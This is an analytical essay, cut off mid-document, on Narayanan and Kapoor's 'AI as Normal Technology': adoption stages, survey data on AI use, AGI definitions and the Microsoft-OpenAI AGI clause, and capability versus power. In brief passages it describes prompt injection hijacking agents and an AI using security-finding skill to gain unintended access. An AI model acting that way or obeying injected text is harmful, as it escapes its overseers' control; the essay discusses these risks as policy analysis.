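# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and its case against AGI and superintelligence thresholds

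## The essay and what its authors mean by "normal"

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how artificial intelligence will change the economy and society. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on April 15, 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They offer this as an alternative to what they see as the dominant view, that AI is becoming a superhuman agent that may escape human control. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Narayanan in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026), called the essay extremely influential.

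Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, according to the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, was a doctoral candidate at the same center in 2025 and had earlier worked on AI at Facebook. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book that Princeton University Press published in September 2024. The "snake oil" was mostly predictive AI, software that forecasts what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will breach bail, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. The economics blogger Jason Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, notes that they were much more positive about generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. He found their case against AI as an existential threat the weaker part of the book, but adds that they have since developed it a good deal. The legal scholar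 Paul Ohm (2026), in Jotwell's *The New "Normal"*, finds the essay's main arguments in unfinished form in the book's fifth chapter.

### The terms of the dispute

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Some writers use the term for AI with roughly human-level intelligence, and others for a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of it is incoherent.

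Those who expect superintelligence soon usually expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design machines better than itself. In a 1993 essay, the novelist Vernor Vinge gave the resulting break in history its popular name, the Singularity. AI 2027, a scenario published two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology", describes a similar process taking place over a few years.

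Alignment means making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. A misaligned system acts against that intention even though nobody wants to cause harm, for instance because its designers specified the goal badly.

### What the essay claims

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they call AI normal technology. They describe current AI as a tool and consider it neither accurate nor useful to think of it as a humanlike mind. They predict that this will remain so for the foreseeable future and that AI's effects will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They also prescribe that people keep control of AI, and argue that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

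The prediction depends partly on people following the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI systems. They add that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. If companies gave AI agents far more authority than Narayanan and Kapoor advise and lost control of them, the forecast would have failed, but the advice would look better than before. This is a sensible position for someone making policy, but it makes the thesis harder to test than a plain forecast.

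Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, reduce the essay's four parts to four questions about how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold, the role of labor in a world with advanced AI, catastrophic risks, and policy. He and Kapoor argue that the effects will take decades because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each move at their own pace. They expect people and organizations to stay in charge, and think a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They consider the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and argue that the main defenses against misuse and misalignment belong outside the model, such as email filters, access controls and the screening of dangerous materials. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks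 and limit harm, and they reject attempts to confine powerful AI to a few actors.

Narayanan and Kapoor state a worldview in the essay and do not try to answer every counterargument. They describe the future they regard as the median outcome, but deliberately attach no probabilities to it. In their view, nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate such numbers, so estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude.

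"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race each other into unsafe civilian uses of AI, noting that nuclear weapons set off an arms race while nuclear power did not. But the same comparison suggests that countries would race to develop military AI, which makes its omission a larger gap than it may seem.

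Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI progress will stop. The essay's second part describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would need but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

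### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to redefine work as thoroughly as it was redefined after the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much of the manual labor that had made up most jobs. They place their expectations for AI's effect on labor toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. Their title is nonetheless easy to misread as a claim that AI doesn't matter much. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, writes that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, even a boring one. That may be a fair description of adoption, but "boring" would be a badly wrong summary of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

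Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their September 2025 guide largely to correct the misreading that "normal" means mundane or predictable. No one could have predicted the effects of cars or social media from the technology alone, because those effects came from how people and technology interacted. The same was already true of AI. Chatbot companions had become common, and some users had developed what the press called "AI psychosis" after long exchanges with flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers. The AI-driven election manipulation that many had thought imminent had not happened by then. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 and whose 2021 forecasts were strikingly accurate about AI's technical progress but not about its social effects. One forecaster's record is weak evidence for a general rule, but it fits the claim that capabilities are easier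 to predict than their consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would be the better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to the history of technology. They propose that society treat everything called AI as it treats other powerful general-purpose technologies. They wrote "as normal technology", not "as a normal technology", because they are not dividing inventions into normal and abnormal ones and classing language models as normal.

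Narayanan and Kapoor say that the thesis, understood this way, is a very weak claim, almost a tautology. A long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that anyone who accepts this picture already accepts the thesis.

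I don't think all the claims that follow are weak, though, and the stronger ones are contentious. A reader can grant that the chain is long and still think that very capable AI will shorten it, for example by building the products and reorganizing the firms. The long chain implies a wait of decades only if the slow links stay slow however capable AI becomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and were unhappy with some of their new supporters, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would have been evidence for or against their view. They even counted GPT-5 as a success of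 sorts, since it chose automatically between a fast model and a slower "thinking" one. Hardly anyone had been using the thinking models before, and the change raised their use dramatically, which Narayanan and Kapoor saw as progress in turning a method into a product.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a reader can accept either the economic or the safety half of their view without the other, because the arguments for the two barely overlap. The economic half is that better models will not by themselves remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety half is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people have been more receptive to the economic half, particularly those responsible for AI strategy in various industries.

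With the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology, after the essay, and shifted their focus from AI's present failings to its medium-term effects. The newsletter has since published pieces that apply the framework to particular cases, including their February 2026 article with Justin Curl on why AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. They are expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

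### Objections to the word and the frame

Some readers think Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast contradicts the label "normal." If AI comes to make most of the large decisions in running a company, as Narayanan has seemed to suggest it might, then it is close to AGI, and society may have to argue about whether such systems are conscious and have rights. The comparison with earlier automation would also fail. Industrial machines replaced physical labor and simple repetitive tasks, and people moved into mental work. If machines do the mental work too, it is much less clear what work people would move into.

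Part of this is a dispute about the word "normal", and the guide's answer that normal things can be enormous settles that part. A chief executive might also rely on many narrow systems rather than one general mind. The question about work is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will specify and oversee what AI does. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disputes this reply, having heard no reason why AI could not do anything a human does, including managing other AIs. Theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. If it will, then almost by definition no jobs remain, and if it won't, some do. That is too quick, because law or public preference might reserve some work for people even if machines can do it at least as well. But theahura is right that the essay's picture of labor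 depends on whether AI will cover that full range.

The education writer Audrey Watters (2026) also objects that "normal" encourages people to accept what they ought to refuse. In her November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She thinks AI still does not work as advertised, and she wonders whether society has simply grown used to the deception. She credits Narayanan and Kapoor with resisting the "doomers", whose story gives technology all the agency and people none. But she argues that calling AI the latest in a line of mainstream technologies is another story of inevitability, in which science and technology always move toward "progress". Against this, she cites the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers and scientists align themselves with owners and government agencies in order to practice their calling at all, rather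 than serving some neutral progress.

Watters acknowledges that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. The earlier book's title referred mainly to predictive AI, so the new title is less of a reversal than she suggests. She also takes "normal" to mean mundane, a reading the guide rejects, and the essay opens by rejecting the idea that technology determines its own future. But her point about refusal still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor write a good deal about how governments can help AI spread and who should share the gains, and much less about when a school or workplace should decide to do without it. The guide ends by agreeing with AI's boosters that AI is not going away and will not become a niche technology that most people can ignore.

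Farrell is dissatisfied for a different reason. He thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the Knight Institute, he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi start instead from the idea of a social technology, by which they mean a systematic way of reorganizing relations among people. They argue that AI is a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies. All of these compress a complicated world into summaries that people can act on, and the information each summary leaves out can determine who wins.

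Their clearest example is nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Trade grew, but the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade, and they kept the difference in price. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar struggles over language models, which compress vast bodies of text in a way that works well on average but sacrifices rare cases. A government office that used one to summarize public comments might see the broad patterns but miss the one letter reporting a problem nobody had thought of.

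The two frames conflict less than their titles suggest. Farrell also thinks new technology spreads slowly, because it requires social transformations that people fight over. He and Shalizi cite the article on legal services by Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan to support the point that established firms will use AI to protect their position. Farrell and Shalizi disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what deserves attention. They date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, regard it as still under way, and list a joint text by Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 group among the "irresolvable fights" over timelines that distract from it. Their approach is more useful for working out who will gain and lose from AI in a particular institution, but it offers little help with whether AI could become uncontrollable within a few years, a question they would rather stop asking.

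Ohm likes the label, partly because people will misunderstand it. He predicts a "constructive misinterpretation" in which readers bristle at hearing generative AI called normal, then learn that the word is relative to much more extraordinary claims. The phrase also makes room for many groups, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators, who agree that ordinary politics and law can deal with AI and perhaps on little else. But a label this broad can also attract people for a reason that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, as the GPT-5 episode showed. Ohm himself would have liked less about resilience and more about the few companies and investors whose power AI stands to increase.

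Ohm values the label most for putting the burden of proof on those who say the coming years will be unlike anything in the history of technology. Theahura answers that the burden has already shifted, because AI has kept doing things people said it could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of those advances and still reply that a new ability is only the start of a long process.

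## From new methods to economic change: the stages and what slows them

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from new methods to economic change into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it may require changes to firms, norms and laws. Obstacles outside the AI model slow each stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them speed limits.

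In his World Bank slides, Narayanan traces AI programming through the stages. The invention was the language model, and the innovation was the AI code editor, which puts a model inside the program where developers write software. Individuals then began to make simple apps for themselves. He calls the last stage "extreme personalization", presumably meaning that people would routinely have software made to fit their own needs.

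| Stage | Example | Suitable measure | Main speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Uplift studies | Unreliability; the last steps from model to product |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Reorganizing firms; laws and norms |

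A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. An uplift study gives a tool to some workers and not to others, then compares their work. Each measure suits one stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers overestimate AI's effects because they treat benchmarks as measures of products.

The stages also feed back into each other. People who use a product expose its faults, developers fix them, and the better product attracts more users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades mainly because of this loop.

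### From a model to a working product

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a ladder of generality, in which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, programmers only had to collect examples instead of devising the logic for every task. With a language model, a translation app takes hardly any work. One common picture of AGI puts it at the top of the ladder, where nobody would need to build applications at all.

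Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses methods with products. The "bitter lesson" in AI research is that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the lesson for methods but say it has never been close to true for products. The recommender systems that choose posts on social media use increasingly general models but still need on the order of a million lines of ordinary code around them.

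Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But a crash does far more harm than a lost game of chess, so developers could expand driving only a little in each round. The process took more than two decades.

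Narayanan and Kapoor see the same "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. That failure rate may be tolerable when the agent drafts a report, which a person can correct, but not when it spends the user's money.

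Much of what an organization's staff know is tacit, so AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each sector or even each organization. Privacy concerns limit how much of what it learns companies can share. New knowledge about people is even slower to acquire, because testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

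### What a bar exam score measures

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this score is very weak evidence of whether AI can practice law. The exam gives more weight to subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, than to skills that are hard to test in a standardized format. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

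Better exams would not fully capture AI's effect on law, because the tasks that would change the profession most are the hardest to put into a benchmark. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has clear right answers, but preparing a court filing involves strategy, about which good lawyers disagree. Forecasts that rely on exams have the same weakness. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about "human-machine intelligence parity" defines parity by exam questions in math, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that forecast nearly uninformative about AI's effects.

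Narayanan and Kapoor prefer uplift studies, which in their reading generally show that AI brings modest benefits and assists workers more than it replaces them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes one in law, where a reasoning model and a specialized legal tool each improved the quality of work on most tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) examines Microsoft's Copilot in ordinary workplaces. Workers who used it in at least half the weeks spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less. The average reduction among everyone offered the tool was 1.3 hours, because many seldom used it.

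### Hospitals and factories

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI diffuses slowly where mistakes are dangerous, citing their earlier work on predictive AI. They had compiled about 50 applications, including criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked factors, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used.

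Narayanan and Kapoor's cautionary case is a tool from the hospital software supplier Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting the illness from the response to it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers made a related error by dating the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. Michigan researchers checked close to 40,000 hospitalizations with a better definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. On a scale where 50% is guessing, the tool's accuracy fell from Epic's 76–83% to 63%.

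The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than they suggest. They blame complex models, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, identify the first version as a form of logistic regression, one of the older and simpler techniques. Safety concerns also did little to slow its adoption. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025, although several outside tests had found that it performed poorly.

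The second version of Epic's sepsis model supports the other half of their argument, that products improve slowly and locally. Epic released it in 2022, four years after the first. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found that it outperformed the original in all four. Yet when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold this required ranged from a risk score of 14 to 37 out of 100, even though each system had tuned the model on its own patients, so one system's threshold was a poor guide to another's.

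Electricity brought a similar delay to factories, though safety was not the main obstacle. Citing the economic historian Paul David, Narayanan and Kapoor write that electricity's productivity gains were hard to find for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. The redesign also changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and industries had to experiment to discover what worked. If AI follows this pattern, firms that add a chatbot to their existing routines should see small gains at first.

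### Reach, intensity and economic effect

Headlines in 2024 reported that 40% of US adults used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours gives 25% at both ends of the ranges, which implies that work done with AI was 25% more productive.

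That 25% is an assumption. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, took it from the median of five randomized studies, and warned that results from small studies might not hold across the economy. In their own survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64, they asked how often and how long people used AI, but did not measure productivity. In a February 2025 revision, they instead asked users how many extra hours the same work would have taken without AI. The answers implied a saving of 1.4% of all work hours.

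The same survey now supplies data for Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, whose latest wave is from August 2026. Nordqvist (2026) gives the May figures in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*.

| Survey wave | Adults using AI (reach) | Workers using it for work (reach) | Share of work hours (intensity) | Work hours saved, by users' estimates (economic effect) |
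|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 39.4% | 28.0% | 0.5–3.5% | Not reported |
| August and November 2024 | 39% | 26% | 1–5% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Not reported | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

By August 2026, three in five adults used AI, but only about one work hour in 19 involved it. The reported time savings equal roughly 40% of the time spent using AI, well above the assumed 25%. The share of workers using AI was no higher in August than in November 2025, when it was 40.7%, though the fall since May may be noise.

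Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI was spreading faster than the personal computer, partly because a computer cost so much more to try. That doubt now looks wrong for the share of workers reached, since by the tracker's comparison AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. The comparison leaves out hours of use, so it doesn't refute their point about intensity.

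Other surveys of AI adoption give widely varying results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed reports a survey of executives in which 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. Both figures can be right because a few large firms employ many people. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a February Gallup poll in which half of employees used AI at work but only 13% used it daily.

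Use also varies a good deal between people in the same line of work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In most occupations, fewer than half the workers use AI. Use is growing much faster than average in some fields. In the sciences, the AI-assisted share of work hours rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to spring 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

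Evidence of economic effects is thinner, and much of it comes from asking people how much time they think they save. In a separate survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users' working time fell by 3.8% on average, but about half of them saved almost nothing. Saving time also doesn't necessarily increase output, since workers may use it for longer breaks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* cites Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, firms were increasingly mentioning AI when they discussed productivity with investors, but its effects were not clear in aggregate data.

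This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's model predicts. But it is weak evidence against AI 2027, because that scenario takes place mainly in the AI companies, the government and the military. Offices elsewhere could keep using AI lightly until quite late in the scenario.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis prediction tool, but a doctor can start using a chatbot alone. The reply treats the old predictive tools as relics of the 2010s that language models have bypassed. It also cites the time X's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X took it down briefly, and millions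 of people went on asking it factual questions.

The reply cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure is poor evidence of how many doctors do this because, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), the survey covered just over 100 physicians and included only those who already used general-purpose language models. In a survey of 1,006 British general practitioners that DailyAI's *AI in the doctor's office* (2024) describes, 20% used generative AI.

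The direction was still right. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. They used it for an average of 2.3 purposes each, most commonly summarizing research and writing up care. So AI has reached most doctors quickly, largely through tasks where they can check the result.

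Bick and colleagues' 2024 survey gives mixed support to the claim that individuals bypass their institutions. Far more workers used AI than firms' official adoption could explain, which suggests that many did not wait for a company policy. But 83% of workers whose employers encouraged AI used it, against 7% of the rest. These figures imply that about four in five workplace users had their employer's encouragement. The gap is too large to treat institutions as irrelevant, though employers may have encouraged people who were already keen.

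The AI Futures Project also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. It argues that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could ask a chatbot for a tariff formula in a single session. The group thinks the latter may have happened in April 2025, though the government denied it. The tariff example is a good one because a single bad answer could affect world trade. The Amazon example supports "AI as Normal Technology" more than it supports the group, since those few minutes matter only because of warehouses and delivery networks that took decades to build.

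The group prefers to measure what users pay for AI, which it says is growing historically fast. Revenue shows that buyers value AI or expect to, but it measures AI companies' income, and their customers may still be paying for experiments that haven't yet raised output.

Software is the strongest case for rapid change. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. AI's effect on productivity is less clear. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 95% of 162 respondents felt more productive, and 43% thought they could do an eight-hour task in four. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) found no pronounced overall shift in developers' perceived productivity. AI also spreads unusually easily in programming because developers can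 test code before anyone relies on it.

### Learning without practice on the job

The AI Futures Project's deeper objection concerns the learning loop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI needed far more data than people do, and that this could change. It expects data efficiency to improve, perhaps beyond the human level. It applies the same reasoning to social knowledge, asking how efficient a model would have to become to learn from ChatGPT's several hundred million daily conversations.

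This weakens the claim that learning must take decades, but it does less to reduce the need to prove safety. If a car learned to drive in twenty hours, its developers would still have to show that it rarely kills anyone, and measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a great many miles of driving. Society accepts teenage drivers partly because it has long experience of how teenagers drive.

Narayanan discussed the question with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation for the magazine Asterisk. Cotra asks whether skills learned where data is plentiful, such as games and code, might transfer to work where it is scarce. For example, an AI trained on ten million rounds of video games might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's long tasks instead of 10 million. Narayanan agrees that strong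 transfer, or convincing simulations, would count against his thesis. The best evidence against it would be an AI developing a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory.

They also disagree about reliability. Cotra suspects that the gap comes from one or two missing abilities, especially the ability to notice and correct one's own errors. In the 20-step example, an agent that caught nine in ten of its mistakes would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 36%. Narayanan thinks the gap will probably take a long time to close, but grants that it might not. He would find even a slow and expensive agent "super convincing" if it were reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, because he expects costs to fall. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

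Cotra then asks how Narayanan would respond if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He answers that this would be "a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. He recalls that when GPT-4 appeared, everyone expected such agents within a week, but developers then ran into half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email hijacks the agent. If developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

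OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, consumer agents launched in autumn 2026, arrived within Cotra's period. Her condition is about how well an assistant works, so their launch alone does not meet it. Sign-ups would not show that it had been met either, since people try many products that they soon abandon. A better sign would be how many users let an agent book a flight without checking its work, and how often they regret it. How the agents become dependable also matters. If they handled email and travel dependably from the first day, laboratory training would have achieved what Narayanan thought required practice in the world. If they become dependable only after millions of people have run into their mistakes, they will have followed the same path as self-driving cars, though perhaps much faster.

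## Why the authors reject AGI and superintelligence as thresholds

If AI's effects depend on products and adoption, no single level of capability should change the world by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter in May 2025. They argue that businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI. Their separate case against superintelligence rests on claims about what intelligence is and where people's power comes from, so it could fail even if they are right about AGI.

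### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to OpenAI's o3, a model trained to search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called it a "jagged" AGI because it was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how observers could be unsure whether anyone had reached such a momentous milestone.

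Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion proved to the Manhattan Project's scientists that they had succeeded, and the bomb soon helped end the Second World War and reordered world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such clear proof of AGI, so the people running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would not know when they had finished. They don't expect AGI to have immediate effects either. They also think a short lead over China matters little. They estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind, and they expect the country that uses AI better over decades to gain more than the one that builds a given model first. But they again leave out military AI, where a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

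Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in every kind of definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system does that depends on the world as much as on the system. However capable an AI is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, require observations that researchers don't know how to make. Most definitions rely on test scores, which a company can raise without building anything useful. Only definitions based on economic impact guarantee large effects, and nobody can confirm that a system meets one until those effects have arrived.

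Automation also keeps changing which work is economically valuable. When machines take over a task, its cost and value fall, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. An AI that could do nearly all the paid work of 2025 might therefore do a much smaller share of the paid work of 2045. Theahura's objection about supervising AI applies here too, since machines may learn the new tasks.

Microsoft and OpenAI spent years trying to base contract terms on AGI. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when the "pre-AGI" period would end. According to press reports he cites, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach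 AGI when its systems could earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue would both last until AGI.

The companies replaced those terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

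The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is too vague to act on. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried using a profit target and a panel of experts to decide when AGI had been reached, then settled for calendar dates. The episode also shows that people can agree to attach consequences to a declaration of AGI. Until April, such a declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, regardless of the system's effect on the economy.

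Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would also drop the term "AGI" but keep the idea of thresholds. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. The vagueness did little harm while AI was far from all of them. AI now meets some definitions and falls well short of others, so people who use the term may mean entirely different things. Toner suggests that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

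In their subtitle, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, but their text is less absolute. They concede that recursive self-improvement may be possible, that it could cause some discontinuities, and that society needs early warning of it, but they deny that a definition of AGI would capture it. Toner's position is similar, but her wording is more useful because she specifies what to watch for.

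### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case against superintelligence by denying that intelligence fits on a single scale, particularly across species. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see little sense in comparing it with an unaided person. They compare it with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

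This changes how they think about losing control of AI. In the usual account, AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and then people cannot stop it from acting against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining so much power. They have little faith in alignment as a safeguard. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to align it and hope it will use its power well.

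Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference between capability and power with a definition of "powerful AI" by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. His list includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability. It also includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which an AI can do only if people have set up its environment to allow it. Narayanan defended his view on The Ezra Klein Show on October 9, 2026, in an episode titled "Intelligence Isn't Power" after this distinction. Klein framed the question as whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or is close enough to past technologies that society already has a road map for dealing with it.

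The distinction between capability and power is less clear when a capability is itself a way to gain power. An AI that is very good at finding security flaws could get access that nobody meant to give it.

### Whether people set the limit

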